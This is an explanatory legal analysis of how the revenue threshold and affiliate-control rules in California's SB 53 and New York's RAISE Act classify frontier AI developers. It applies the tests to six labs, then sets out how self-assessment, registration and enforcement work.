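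If the same investor, still owning 25 percent, could also veto the annual budget and the choice of chief executive, and the current chief executive came from the investor's staff, it would have a large say in how the lab operates. The case for control would be much stronger, and the lab's revenue for the test could rise from $80 million to more than $50 billion. Laster describes federal banking regulations that work roughly this way, presuming control when a certain level of voting power is combined with other kinds of influence. Neither AI law lists such combinations, so a lab has to judge for itself whether an investor's rights, taken together, amount to control.

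A supplier can also have influence over a lab. For example, a cloud company that provides nearly all of a lab's computing could cripple it by ending the contract. New York's Insurance Law doesn't count power that comes from a commercial contract "for goods or non-management services" as control, and this exception would cover most computing deals. Rule 405 has no such exception, but a threat to stop supplying a lab is still different from a power to direct its management. A contract that let the cloud company decide which models the lab trained, or when it released them, would be closer to control.

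SEC Rule 410, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Disclaimer of control*, allows a company to disclaim control if there is reasonable doubt that control exists, provided that the company states the material facts. New York's bank regulator can also rule on whether a particular shareholding amounts to control, if a bank or investor applies. SB 53 provides for neither a disclaimer nor a ruling of this kind.

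### Equal joint ventures

Suppose two companies, X and Y, each own half of a lab. The lab earned $20 million last year, X earned $300 million and Y earned $250 million. If both parents control the lab, the total is $570 million and the lab is large. If only one or neither does, the lab is below the threshold.

The FTC would treat both parents as controlling the lab, because each holds 50 percent. Rule 405 is harder to apply, since each parent can block the other but cannot direct the lab alone. A court could decide that they control it jointly, which matches how such ventures usually work. It could also read the singular "a person controlling" literally and find that neither parent controls it. That result would be odd, because it would leave out the revenue of two companies that together decide everything the lab does, even though a sole owner with the same powers would have its revenue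 counted.

The answer changes if X trained the model instead of the joint venture. X then counts its own $300 million and, if it controls the venture, all of the venture's $20 million. It doesn't count Y's revenue, because Y doesn't control X and the two have no common owner. X's total is at most $320 million, which is below the $500 million threshold, so X is a frontier developer but not a large one.

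### Nonprofits and investment funds

A nonprofit that controls a lab is an affiliate like any other parent, even if it owns few or no shares. If its board can appoint and remove most of the lab's directors, it probably has the power to direct the lab's management. It would meet the FTC's test if it had a contractual right to name half of the directors. Its revenue then counts, along with the revenue of any other business it controls.

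Often nobody controls a nonprofit, since it has no shareholders and its directors may choose their own successors. A donor who gives $600 million but gets no say over the board is not an affiliate. A company with the right to appoint most of the board is an affiliate, because it could direct the nonprofit and, through it, the lab. The FTC also considers who is entitled to the nonprofit's money. In one of its examples, a foundation and a university each control a nonprofit hospital because each is entitled to half of its surplus.

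When an investment fund owns a developer, the choice of test can decide whether the developer crosses the $500 million threshold. Suppose a management firm runs two funds, both partnerships. One owns 80 percent of a lab that earned $60 million, and the other owns 70 percent of a supermarket chain that earned $3 billion. The funds have different investors, but the firm decides how both funds vote their shares.

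Under Rule 405, the lab and the supermarket chain are under common control because the firm directs both funds and, through them, both companies. The lab's total is therefore at least $3.06 billion. Under the 1987 merger rule, control of a partnership depends on rights to its profits or assets. If the firm is entitled to only 20 percent of each fund's profits and assets, it controls neither fund, and the supermarket chain's revenue isn't counted. But a pension plan entitled to half of the first fund's profits would control that fund, even if it had no say in any decision. Rule 405 fits the states' wording better, so if a private equity firm owns a lab, the revenue of its other companies will probably count toward the lab's total.

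Either test mostly excludes asset managers that hold small stakes for clients. A 10 percent presumption would include some of them, which is one reason to doubt that a regulator could borrow it without the exceptions that accompany it in New York's Banking Law. One of those exceptions covers most stock that a company acquires in good faith as a fiduciary, meaning on behalf of others.

### Groups and governments: who is a "person"?

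Only a "person" can be an affiliate. New York defines the word with a list of individuals and organizations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's chapter doesn't define it, and the general provisions in Justia's *California Business and Professions Code* (2009) don't define it for the whole code. Individual chapters often have their own definitions, as the home-furnishings chapter does in Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 19002* (2014).

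The phrase about acting in concert matters when several investors control a lab together. Suppose three companies, each with $200 million in revenue, each own 20 percent of a lab that earned $30 million, and they have agreed to vote as a bloc. None of them controls the lab alone, but in New York the three are arguably one person with 60 percent of the votes. If that person's revenue is the sum of its members' revenue, the total is $630 million and the lab is large. The two parents of an equal joint venture would have trouble rebutting the same argument if they ran the venture under a written agreement.

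California could reach the same result less directly. Under section 16 of the Business and Professions Code, the singular includes the plural, so "a person controlling" can also mean several persons controlling. Rule 405's "or otherwise" is broad enough to cover an agreement among shareholders. The lab's best reply would be that the Legislature has named groups elsewhere in the code but not in SB 53. Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 8504* (2011), for example, defines a person to include various organizations "or any combination thereof". The Attorney General could probably still win if the three companies had signed a voting agreement, but would have a harder time if they had merely tended to vote the same way. Section 18 of the Corporations Code, quoted in *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017), helps neither side, since it provides only that a person "includes a corporation as well as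 a natural person".

New York's definition of "person" uses the word "nongovernmental", which affects whose revenue counts for state-owned labs. Suppose a foreign government owns a lab that earned $30 million and an oil company that earned $80 billion. The government is not a person under New York's definition, so it isn't an affiliate and its tax revenue doesn't count. To be an affiliate, the oil company must be a person under common control with the lab, but the definition doesn't require the controller to be a person too. On that reading, the oil company's $80 billion counts.

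The FTC reaches the opposite result for mergers. It treats two corporations controlled by the same foreign state as separate, because it groups companies under an "ultimate parent entity" and a state is not an entity. Even so, its example describes the two as "under common control", the phrase that New York and California use, and neither law requires an ultimate parent. The oil company might do better to argue that it is part of a government, since the word "other" before "nongovernmental organization" implies that the companies on New York's list must be nongovernmental too. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument from a business that sells oil on the open market.

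In California, whether a government's own revenue counts is a more open question, because SB 53 doesn't mention governments. Some California laws expressly include them. For example, CDTFA's *Fee Collection Procedures Law* (2025), published by the state's tax and fee agency, lists cities, counties, the state and the United States as persons. A foreign government could therefore argue that SB 53 leaves it out by not mentioning it. That argument would rarely spare its lab the heavier duties if the government also owned a large commercial company, because that company's revenue could still count.

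## How does the test apply to actual AI companies?

A developer's status under SB 53 in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, and starting January 1, 2027, both states will use 2026 revenue. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so far above $500 million that the open questions about "gross" and "control" don't matter for them. DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence are harder to classify, because both keep their accounts private and neither is known to have trained a frontier model.

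### Which companies have trained a frontier model?

Developers rarely publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the threshold. Estimates for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models are rougher because those companies disclose less about their training runs.

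Spending also suggests which companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour, such a run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is about 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 bill for computing and infrastructure, which was $7.33 billion according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development that year, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's leaked accounts. The venture investor Tunguz lists $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 for the AI division of SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

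Much of this money went to serving customers, running small experiments and building data centers, and the $2 rental price is only an assumption. But even if the run cost ten times as much, about a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 computing budget would have covered it. Google trains its Gemini models on AI chips it designs itself. It also sells computing capacity to other companies, and Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google for hosting, according to Sacra's investment-research profile *Anthropic*. All four companies have almost certainly trained a frontier model, especially since the legal count includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

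The best public evidence suggests that DeepSeek has not crossed the computing threshold. The company reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and the V3 figures don't establish whether any of them used thirty times as much computing.

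### Google DeepMind

Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind and had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, over 800 times the $500 million threshold. Anthropic's hosting commitment alone would probably keep Alphabet above the threshold for years.

The affiliate rule adds Alphabet's revenue to Google DeepMind's, because Alphabet owns all of the lab and therefore controls it under every test of control. Google, not the lab, sells Gemini subscriptions, advertising and cloud services. The lab's British company has reported more than £1 billion of revenue in some years, but this came from research services to other Alphabet companies. If a court counted only money from outside the group, the lab might have almost no revenue of its own.

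It also doesn't matter whether the "developer" is Google DeepMind, Google or Alphabet, since each is an affiliate of the others. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its votes. If they control Alphabet jointly, the revenue of any other business they control jointly would count too, but this would make little difference because Alphabet's $400 billion is already far above the $500 million threshold.

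### OpenAI

OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to 杨. The figures come from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI declined to comment on them. The 2025 figure is about 26 times the $500 million threshold, so errors in the leaked accounts are unlikely to change whether OpenAI exceeds it.

The accounts also show payments of $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, both OpenAI shareholders. OpenAI would still have about $11.9 billion in revenue even if both companies were affiliates, all of these payments were revenue, and a court excluded sales within the group.

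OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's description of the new structure, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. This power counts as control under both Rule 405 (the US securities regulator's definition) and the federal merger rule. The Foundation is therefore an affiliate, and its own revenue counts toward the $500 million, including any gifts that qualify as revenue.

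Nobody outside the Foundation appears to control it. The same description lists eight Foundation directors, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One seat out of eight doesn't give Altman control, so the revenue of other companies he controls probably doesn't count. This could change if evidence showed that the other directors simply did what he wanted.

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, while the Foundation formally kept control, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That stake is below the merger rule's 50 percent threshold. If it carries proportional voting rights, it would trigger New York banking law's presumption of control at 10 percent, but Microsoft could respond that the Foundation chooses every director.

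Microsoft is a major supplier to OpenAI as well as a shareholder. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, as did about 81 percent of the cost of delivering its products. Under Rule 405, though, an Attorney General would need evidence that Microsoft used its position as a supplier to direct OpenAI's management.

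The argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was stronger before the restructuring. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had a claim to roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits, which may have been about one percentage point short of control under the merger rule's profit test. That point could have decided whether a lab with $50 million in revenue met the $500 million test, but OpenAI's own revenue was above $500 million in both 2024 and 2025.

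OpenAI will almost certainly be large in 2027 as well. Its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). At that pace, OpenAI would take in $500 million in less than five days.

### Anthropic

Anthropic crossed the threshold between 2024 and 2025. Its securities filings give the following figures:

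| Period | Revenue | Status it determines |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Below the threshold in 2025, before SB 53 applied |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | Large frontier developer in 2026 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.242 billion | Large frontier developer in 2027 |

Net reporting would lower the 2025 figure only to about $4.1 billion, even if the cloud partners' share were 10 percent of the total. Dina notes that nearly a quarter of the 2025 revenue came from two customers. Without them, about $3.4 billion would remain.

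Of the six companies, Anthropic most clearly crosses the threshold a year before the heavier duties would start. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Lipschultz and Metz put the second quarter at $787 million, which leaves about $373 million for the first. At the second quarter's average pace, Anthropic would have reached $500 million for the year about 15 days into that quarter.

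Anthropic's revenue probably passed $500 million in April 2025. Had SB 53 already been in force, its heavier duties might not have applied to the company for another eight months. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, the law would have required only the basic transparency report.

That result assumes that no large company controlled Anthropic. Amazon and Google both own stakes in it, and adding either one's revenue would have put Anthropic far above $500 million in 2024. Whether either one controlled Anthropic would have mattered a great deal if the law had applied a year earlier, but it makes no difference in 2026.

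Neither Amazon nor Google appears to control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share sale, describes the holders of its Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among them. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public, but carry no votes except where the law requires them. Even a presumption of control at 10 percent ownership would not help the state if it applied only to voting stock.

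The state could still argue that Amazon and Google control Anthropic by contract. Anthropic expects to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111.1 billion with Google over seven to ten years, according to Dina's account of an earlier draft of the filing. Under the Google agreement, Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than it promised. Both companies also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. As suppliers and resellers, they have more influence than ordinary shareholders. But nothing in those terms gives either company a say over Anthropic's directors or its models, so Rule 405 probably wouldn't treat them as controlling it.

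The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Another special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic created this second share for its initial public offering, which it priced on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026).

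There is a strong case that the trust controls Anthropic under Rule 405, because it picks most of the board. There is also a strong case that the founders do, since they can outvote all the other shareholders on most matters and two of them run the company. Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which supports the case for the founders but relies on Nasdaq's definition rather than Rule 405's. A court could find that both the trust and the founders control the company, since the definition of an affiliate doesn't limit a developer to one controller.

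If the seven founders also controlled another company together, its revenue would probably count toward the $500 million. The case for counting its revenue would be weaker if only one of them controlled it. Lichtenberg explains that when most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so no single founder can direct its vote.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

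Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. These deals moved revenue among Musk's businesses but probably did not change the result of the $500 million test.

| Period | Companies in xAI's own corporate group | Companies that count because Musk also controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | xAI | X and SpaceX |
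| March 2025 to February 2026 | xAI and X | SpaceX |
| Since February 2026 | xAI, X and SpaceX | Possibly Tesla |

The total for xAI, X and SpaceX is the same in every row, because Musk's control already made them affiliates before the deals.

SpaceX had $18.67 billion in consolidated revenue in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Tunguz divides this into $11.4 billion from the Starlink satellite internet service, $4.1 billion from space launches and other space work, and $3.2 billion from the AI division. The AI division's revenue is more than six times the threshold, but it includes X's advertising and subscriptions. If X brought in more than $2.7 billion of it, the rest of the division earned less than $500 million. In that case, xAI might have been below the threshold in 2025 if it had never bought X and its affiliates' revenue had not been counted.

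There is strong evidence that Musk controls SpaceX. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that he held 85.1 percent of the votes, according to the company's filing. SpaceX's accounts also suggest that he controlled xAI before the merger, because they include the AI division's 2025 revenue even though SpaceX didn't buy xAI until February 2026. American accounting rules generally require a buyer to combine the two businesses' results for earlier years only when the same owner already controlled both. That matches the states' phrase "under common control", although a court wouldn't have to accept the accountants' conclusion.

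The timing of the merger matters less for the same reason. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, xAI was still separate from SpaceX, but it already owned X, and the AI division's $3.2 billion in revenue was above the $500 million threshold without SpaceX's revenue.

Of the large companies Musk leads, Tesla's status under the test is the least certain. Tesla is outside the SpaceX group, which oversees "virtually all" of his other businesses, according to Social Media Today. Musk is Tesla's chief executive and largest individual shareholder, but has far less than half the votes. A Delaware judge ruled in 2024 that he had controlled Tesla when it negotiated his 2018 pay package, although he held only 21.9 percent of its stock. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in 2025, mainly because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

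The judge's ruling concerned a single transaction, but a court applying SB 53 would have to look at Musk's power over Tesla generally. His position as chief executive, his stake and his history with the board would support a finding of control under Rule 405. The merger rule would probably exclude Tesla, because Musk has less than half the votes. Adding Tesla's revenue of more than $90 billion would multiply xAI's total several times but wouldn't change its status.

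xAI may also be able to pass $500 million by renting its computers to a competitor. According to Dina, agreements with xAI could give Anthropic up to $84.5 billion worth of computing capacity through 2029, although Anthropic has more freedom to leave these contracts than its other computing deals. The rent would count like any other revenue, so a lab whose chatbot had no paying users could become a large frontier developer as a landlord.

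### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that lets anyone download its models' weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund firm that paid for DeepSeek's early research. Lipschultz and Metz reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek was preparing for an initial public offering and could file by the end of the year. A prospectus would probably include its revenue and main owners, but until DeepSeek publishes one, outsiders largely have to guess at both of those parts of the test.

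DeepSeek said in March 2025 that it would take in $562,027 a day if it charged full price for all use of its models, which comes to about $205 million a year. It said its actual revenue was much lower because many people used the models for free and others received discounts. On that evidence, DeepSeek's annual revenue was well below $500 million in early 2025. It could have grown a lot since then, as Anthropic's did.

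If Liang controls both companies, they are affiliates and High-Flyer's revenue counts toward the total. The fees it charges clients are revenue, but the money it invests for them is not. Suppose a hedge fund firm manages $10 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus 20 percent of profits. If its funds gain 5 percent, it earns $200 million in fees. If they gain 21 percent, it earns $520 million. Whether an AI lab with the same owner exceeds the $500 million threshold could therefore depend on how well the funds performed that year.

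The funds might also be affiliates, because the firm decides what they buy and sell. If a court counted the full price of every share the funds sold, DeepSeek's total could pass $500 million almost immediately, but a court would more likely count fees and perhaps net gains.

The revenue test matters for DeepSeek only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 operations. Its V3 model used far fewer. If a newer model did cross that threshold, DeepSeek could still dispute whether either state's law reaches a company in China. New York would have the easier argument if companies in New York run the downloadable model on their own computers, because the RAISE Act covers models operated at least partly in the state.

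### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligent system before selling any other product. By the spring of 2025, it had raised about $3 billion from investors but had no known revenue from customers.

That is enough money to train a frontier model, since a run costing $140 million would use less than 5 percent of it. But the company has published no training figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it has spent the money on one very large run or on many small ones, and therefore whether it is already a frontier developer.

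It probably falls below the $500 million threshold. Even if interest counted as revenue, $3 billion earning 4 percent would bring in only $120 million a year.

Only an affiliate's revenue could then put the company over the threshold. News reports in 2025 named Alphabet and Nvidia among its investors, and either one's revenue would be enough. Nothing public suggests that either controls the company, but private labs don't usually publish their shareholder agreements. If a clause gave one of these investors the right to choose most of the directors, that investor's revenue would count and the company would be over the threshold, but outsiders might not find out about the clause.

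If Safe Superintelligence started selling a product in February 2027, its sales could not affect its status until January 2028. If Alphabet instead bought the company that February, its status would probably change immediately. Alphabet would become an affiliate on the day of the purchase, and under the natural reading, Alphabet's 2026 revenue would count from then.

### Results for the six companies

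The results below are for 2026, based on revenue in 2025. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will almost certainly have the same status in 2027.

| Company | Trained a frontier model? | Revenue in 2025 | Who controls it? | Do affiliates change the answer? | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Almost certainly | More than $400 billion for Alphabet | Alphabet | Yes, if only the lab's sales outside the group count as its own revenue | Clear: yes |
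| OpenAI | Almost certainly | $13.07 billion | OpenAI Foundation | No | Clear: yes |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | $4.585 billion | Long-Term Benefit Trust, and probably the co-founders since November 2026 | No | Clear: yes |
| xAI | Yes, on Epoch AI's estimate | $3.2 billion for the AI division, including X; $18.67 billion for all of SpaceX | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Possibly, if X's revenue is left out of xAI's own | Clear: yes |
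| DeepSeek | Unknown; V3 was far below the threshold | Unknown | Probably Liang Wenfeng | Possibly, through High-Flyer | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | None known | Unknown; no sign that a large investor does | Only if a large investor has control | Probable: no |

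## Who decides whether a developer is covered, and who checks?

Each developer decides for itself whether it is a large frontier developer. No agency in California or New York designates developers, and neither law provides for a ruling in advance. Morrison Foerster advises companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models to assess whether they qualify. A company that gets this wrong may not be told for a long time, especially in California, which has no register of large frontier developers.

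### Six questions for the developer

Suppose a lab used 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training run and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning. It earned $310 million last year. Its owner, a holding company with no revenue of its own, also owns 70 percent of a payroll-software company that earned $240 million. The lab has to answer six questions:

1. Did it train the model? Companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. California's definition has the same wording. This lab trained its own model.
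2. How much computing did the model take? The original run is below 10^26 operations, but reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the lab is a frontier developer. To work this out, it needs logs for every stage of training that show how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed.
3. Does New York's law reach the model, and does an exemption apply? The lab needs to know where its staff, servers and customers are.
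4. Did the lab's own revenue exceed $500 million in the last calendar year? If so, it can normally stop here, because affiliates would only add to the total. This lab's $310 million doesn't settle the matter.
5. Who are its affiliates? The lab needs share registers, voting agreements and rights to appoint directors for every company between it and its ultimate owner, and a list of whatever else that owner controls. Here the affiliates are the holding company and the payroll-software company.
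6. How much did they all earn together? The lab needs calendar-year accounts for each affiliate, with sales between them marked. The total is $310 million + $240 million = $550 million, so the lab is a large frontier developer.

It is harder to tell whether a company is a frontier developer when it fine-tunes a frontier model it downloaded from another developer. The fine-tuned model may still be a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training run counts toward the threshold. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold. A company that adds only 10^23 operations of fine-tuning to another developer's model is therefore probably not a frontier developer. Because the definition covers intended use, a lab partway through a training run also has to count the operations it plans to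 use. Its approved budgets and chip reservations would be evidence of that plan.

A lab may not be able to answer the last two questions from its own files. Neither law requires the payroll-software company to show the lab its accounts, and the lab may not know everything its owner controls. Neither definition exempts a developer that didn't know. A lab in a large business group would be wise to get a contractual right to the figures, since it has to repeat the calculation every January and after any deal that changes who controls it.

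The developer doesn't have to record how it decided whether it is covered. When it publishes a redacted document, both laws require it to keep the unredacted version for five years, but this rule doesn't cover revenue or ownership records. A dated memo showing the calculation could still help, because the size of a fine in either state depends on the violation's severity. A developer that had checked carefully and made a mistake would have a better case for a small fine than one that never checked.

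### California: no register

The lab in the example does not file a form in California declaring its status. It would show that it considers itself large by publishing a frontier AI framework, adding risk summaries to its transparency reports, and sending the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. Anyone can read the framework and the transparency reports, but the assessments are confidential, and within the agency only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

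A published framework is weak evidence that a company is covered. SB 53 doesn't require the framework to cite the law, and the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A lab could publish one as good practice while believing that its revenue was below $500 million. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is stronger evidence because the company published it for SB 53, in December 2025, separately from its older voluntary safety policy.

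A missing framework is even harder to interpret, because an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer has too little revenue, has never trained a frontier model, or is breaking the law.

SB 53 has no separate penalty for a company that misjudges whether it is covered. The Attorney General would have to sue over a duty the company failed to meet as a result, such as publishing a framework, and prove that the company was a large frontier developer at the time. Good faith would not be a complete defense, because the law's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements.

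A company could probably misreport its revenue in public without breaking SB 53's honesty rules, because those rules cover statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and its compliance with the framework. A false revenue figure given to investors could still break securities law.

### How a wrong answer could come to light

California's Attorney General can demand documents before suing. Attorney General Rob Bonta did this in September 2026 while investigating incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. It could similarly subpoena a lab's training logs, shareholder agreements and accounts, but it would first need a reason to suspect that lab.

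An employee could supply the reason. SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only safety staff, who may know how much computing a model took but probably don't know what the owner's other companies earned. An accountant is more likely to know about the revenue, but has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Safety staff may also lack a safe way to raise the issue inside the company, because only large frontier developers must run an anonymous reporting channel. A company that has wrongly decided it is not large probably won't have set one up.

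Public accounts can also reveal a mistake, though sometimes late. Anthropic's filing for its public share sale in 2026 included its revenue for 2024 and 2025. If a private lab had wrongly treated itself as small in 2025, a similar filing could have exposed the error a year later. Companies that stay private may never publish the figures, and leaks are unreliable. For the lab in the example, an outsider would need to find the model's total computing, the common owner and the payroll-software company's revenue.

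The state could also learn about the lab from an incident report, because every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. A report would show that the lab had trained a frontier model. The Office of Emergency Services can pass the report to other state agencies, and someone there could ask why the lab had no framework. The office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, must be anonymized, so the public would not learn the lab's name from them.

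California's best-known enforcement disputes so far have involved OpenAI, whose revenue is far above $500 million. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The dispute was about compliance, and nobody needed to calculate OpenAI's revenue. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

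Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. One of the accusations is public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. It applies to companies of any size, so a state using it against a smaller lab wouldn't have to show that the lab's revenue had passed $500 million.

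### New York's disclosure statement

New York requires large frontier developers to identify themselves. Section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a license but has no approval step, so a developer meets the requirement by filing a complete statement and paying.

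The statement gives the developer's names, its head office and New York addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. A private company must list every beneficial owner (the real owner behind any nominee) who holds 5 percent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more.

Those two thresholds can produce very different lists. Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent would have to appear in OpenAI's statement while OpenAI is private, but not if it were publicly traded. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and may have no owner to list, except possibly its founders' company, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Section 1428 doesn't specify whether a 50 percent "interest" means votes or a share of the company's value.

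Neither list shows whether a developer has counted the right affiliates. The lab in the example would name the holding company but not the payroll-software company, which owns no part of the lab. Section 1428 itself doesn't require developers to report revenue either. DIGIT could ask about affiliates and revenue on its form, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

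But only companies that already accept that they are covered would file the form. If the lab overlooked the payroll-software company's revenue, it would put its total at $310 million and not file. DIGIT would then never receive the name of the holding company, which could have led it to the missing $240 million.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. The section has no procedure for a developer to withdraw when its revenue falls below $500 million, so the public list could include companies that no longer have the heavier duties.

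Registered developers also pay for the regulator "in pro rata shares". The section doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue. If the regulator's costs were $6 million and five developers split them equally, each would pay $1.2 million. A sixth developer would cut that to $1 million, so registered companies would have a financial reason to tell DIGIT about a competitor that hadn't filed.

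### The penalty for not filing

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information. That is $365,000 for a full year, or about 0.07 percent of $500 million. DIGIT can impose the fine without going to court, but it must first give the developer notice and a hearing. It can also collect the developer's unpaid share of costs, so a developer wouldn't save that money by staying off the register.

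The fine alone gives a company little reason to register if it thinks nobody will notice. But a company that didn't register would probably also have no framework, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the duty to have one. Section 1427 also penalizes large frontier developers for failing to "transmit" certain documents. The disclosure statement may be one of them, which would expose the company to a second claim.

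Section 1428 forbids an unregistered large developer to operate its model in New York, so a court order enforcing that ban could harm a company more than any of these fines. The Act's penalty sections authorize only monetary penalties. But New York's Attorney General has a general power to seek orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law, and could try to use it against a developer that refused to file.

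A company could use the wording of the penalty clause to contest a fine. The duty to file applies to a "large frontier developer" with a "frontier model", but the fine applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The New York State Senate's text of the Act's definitions doesn't include "large frontier model". This is probably a drafting mistake, and the drafters meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. DIGIT could respond that the clause penalizes operating without a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

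A company could respond that "large" must describe the model, that the Act doesn't define how large a model must be, and that courts often read unclear penalties in favor of the accused. This argument probably wouldn't succeed, since it would leave the fine with no clear use, but it might still delay the first contested case.

### DIGIT, the public list and the Attorney General

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, as EconoTimes reported. Marc Gilman, whom Governor Hochul named deputy director for the RAISE Act in September, was the new office's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Staff from the Department of Financial Services with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more.

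DIGIT does not appear to have adopted a rule on how to count revenue or identify affiliates. Section 1429 gives it the power to do so (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). It could define "control" or specify whether to count revenue before or after a reseller's cut, as long as the rule interpreted the statute and didn't rewrite it. New York agencies normally have to accept public comments on a proposed rule for 60 days, so an ordinary rule proposed in December would come too late for the January 1 deadline.

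Section 1429 may also give DIGIT a way to reach companies that don't register. It lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to state each year whether it is large and how it worked this out. DIGIT would then have a calculation to check, including for the lab that left out its sister company. A developer might object that the section's examples concern incidents and safety plans, not company accounts.

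DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that in mid-November neither the Act nor the state's announcement named any company that was covered or had registered, and that the portal was behind a login. Once the list appears, journalists and competitors will be able to compare it with the labs known to train very large models. The list could also help California because the two states' definitions match, so a company that registered in New York would have trouble telling California that its revenue was below $500 million.

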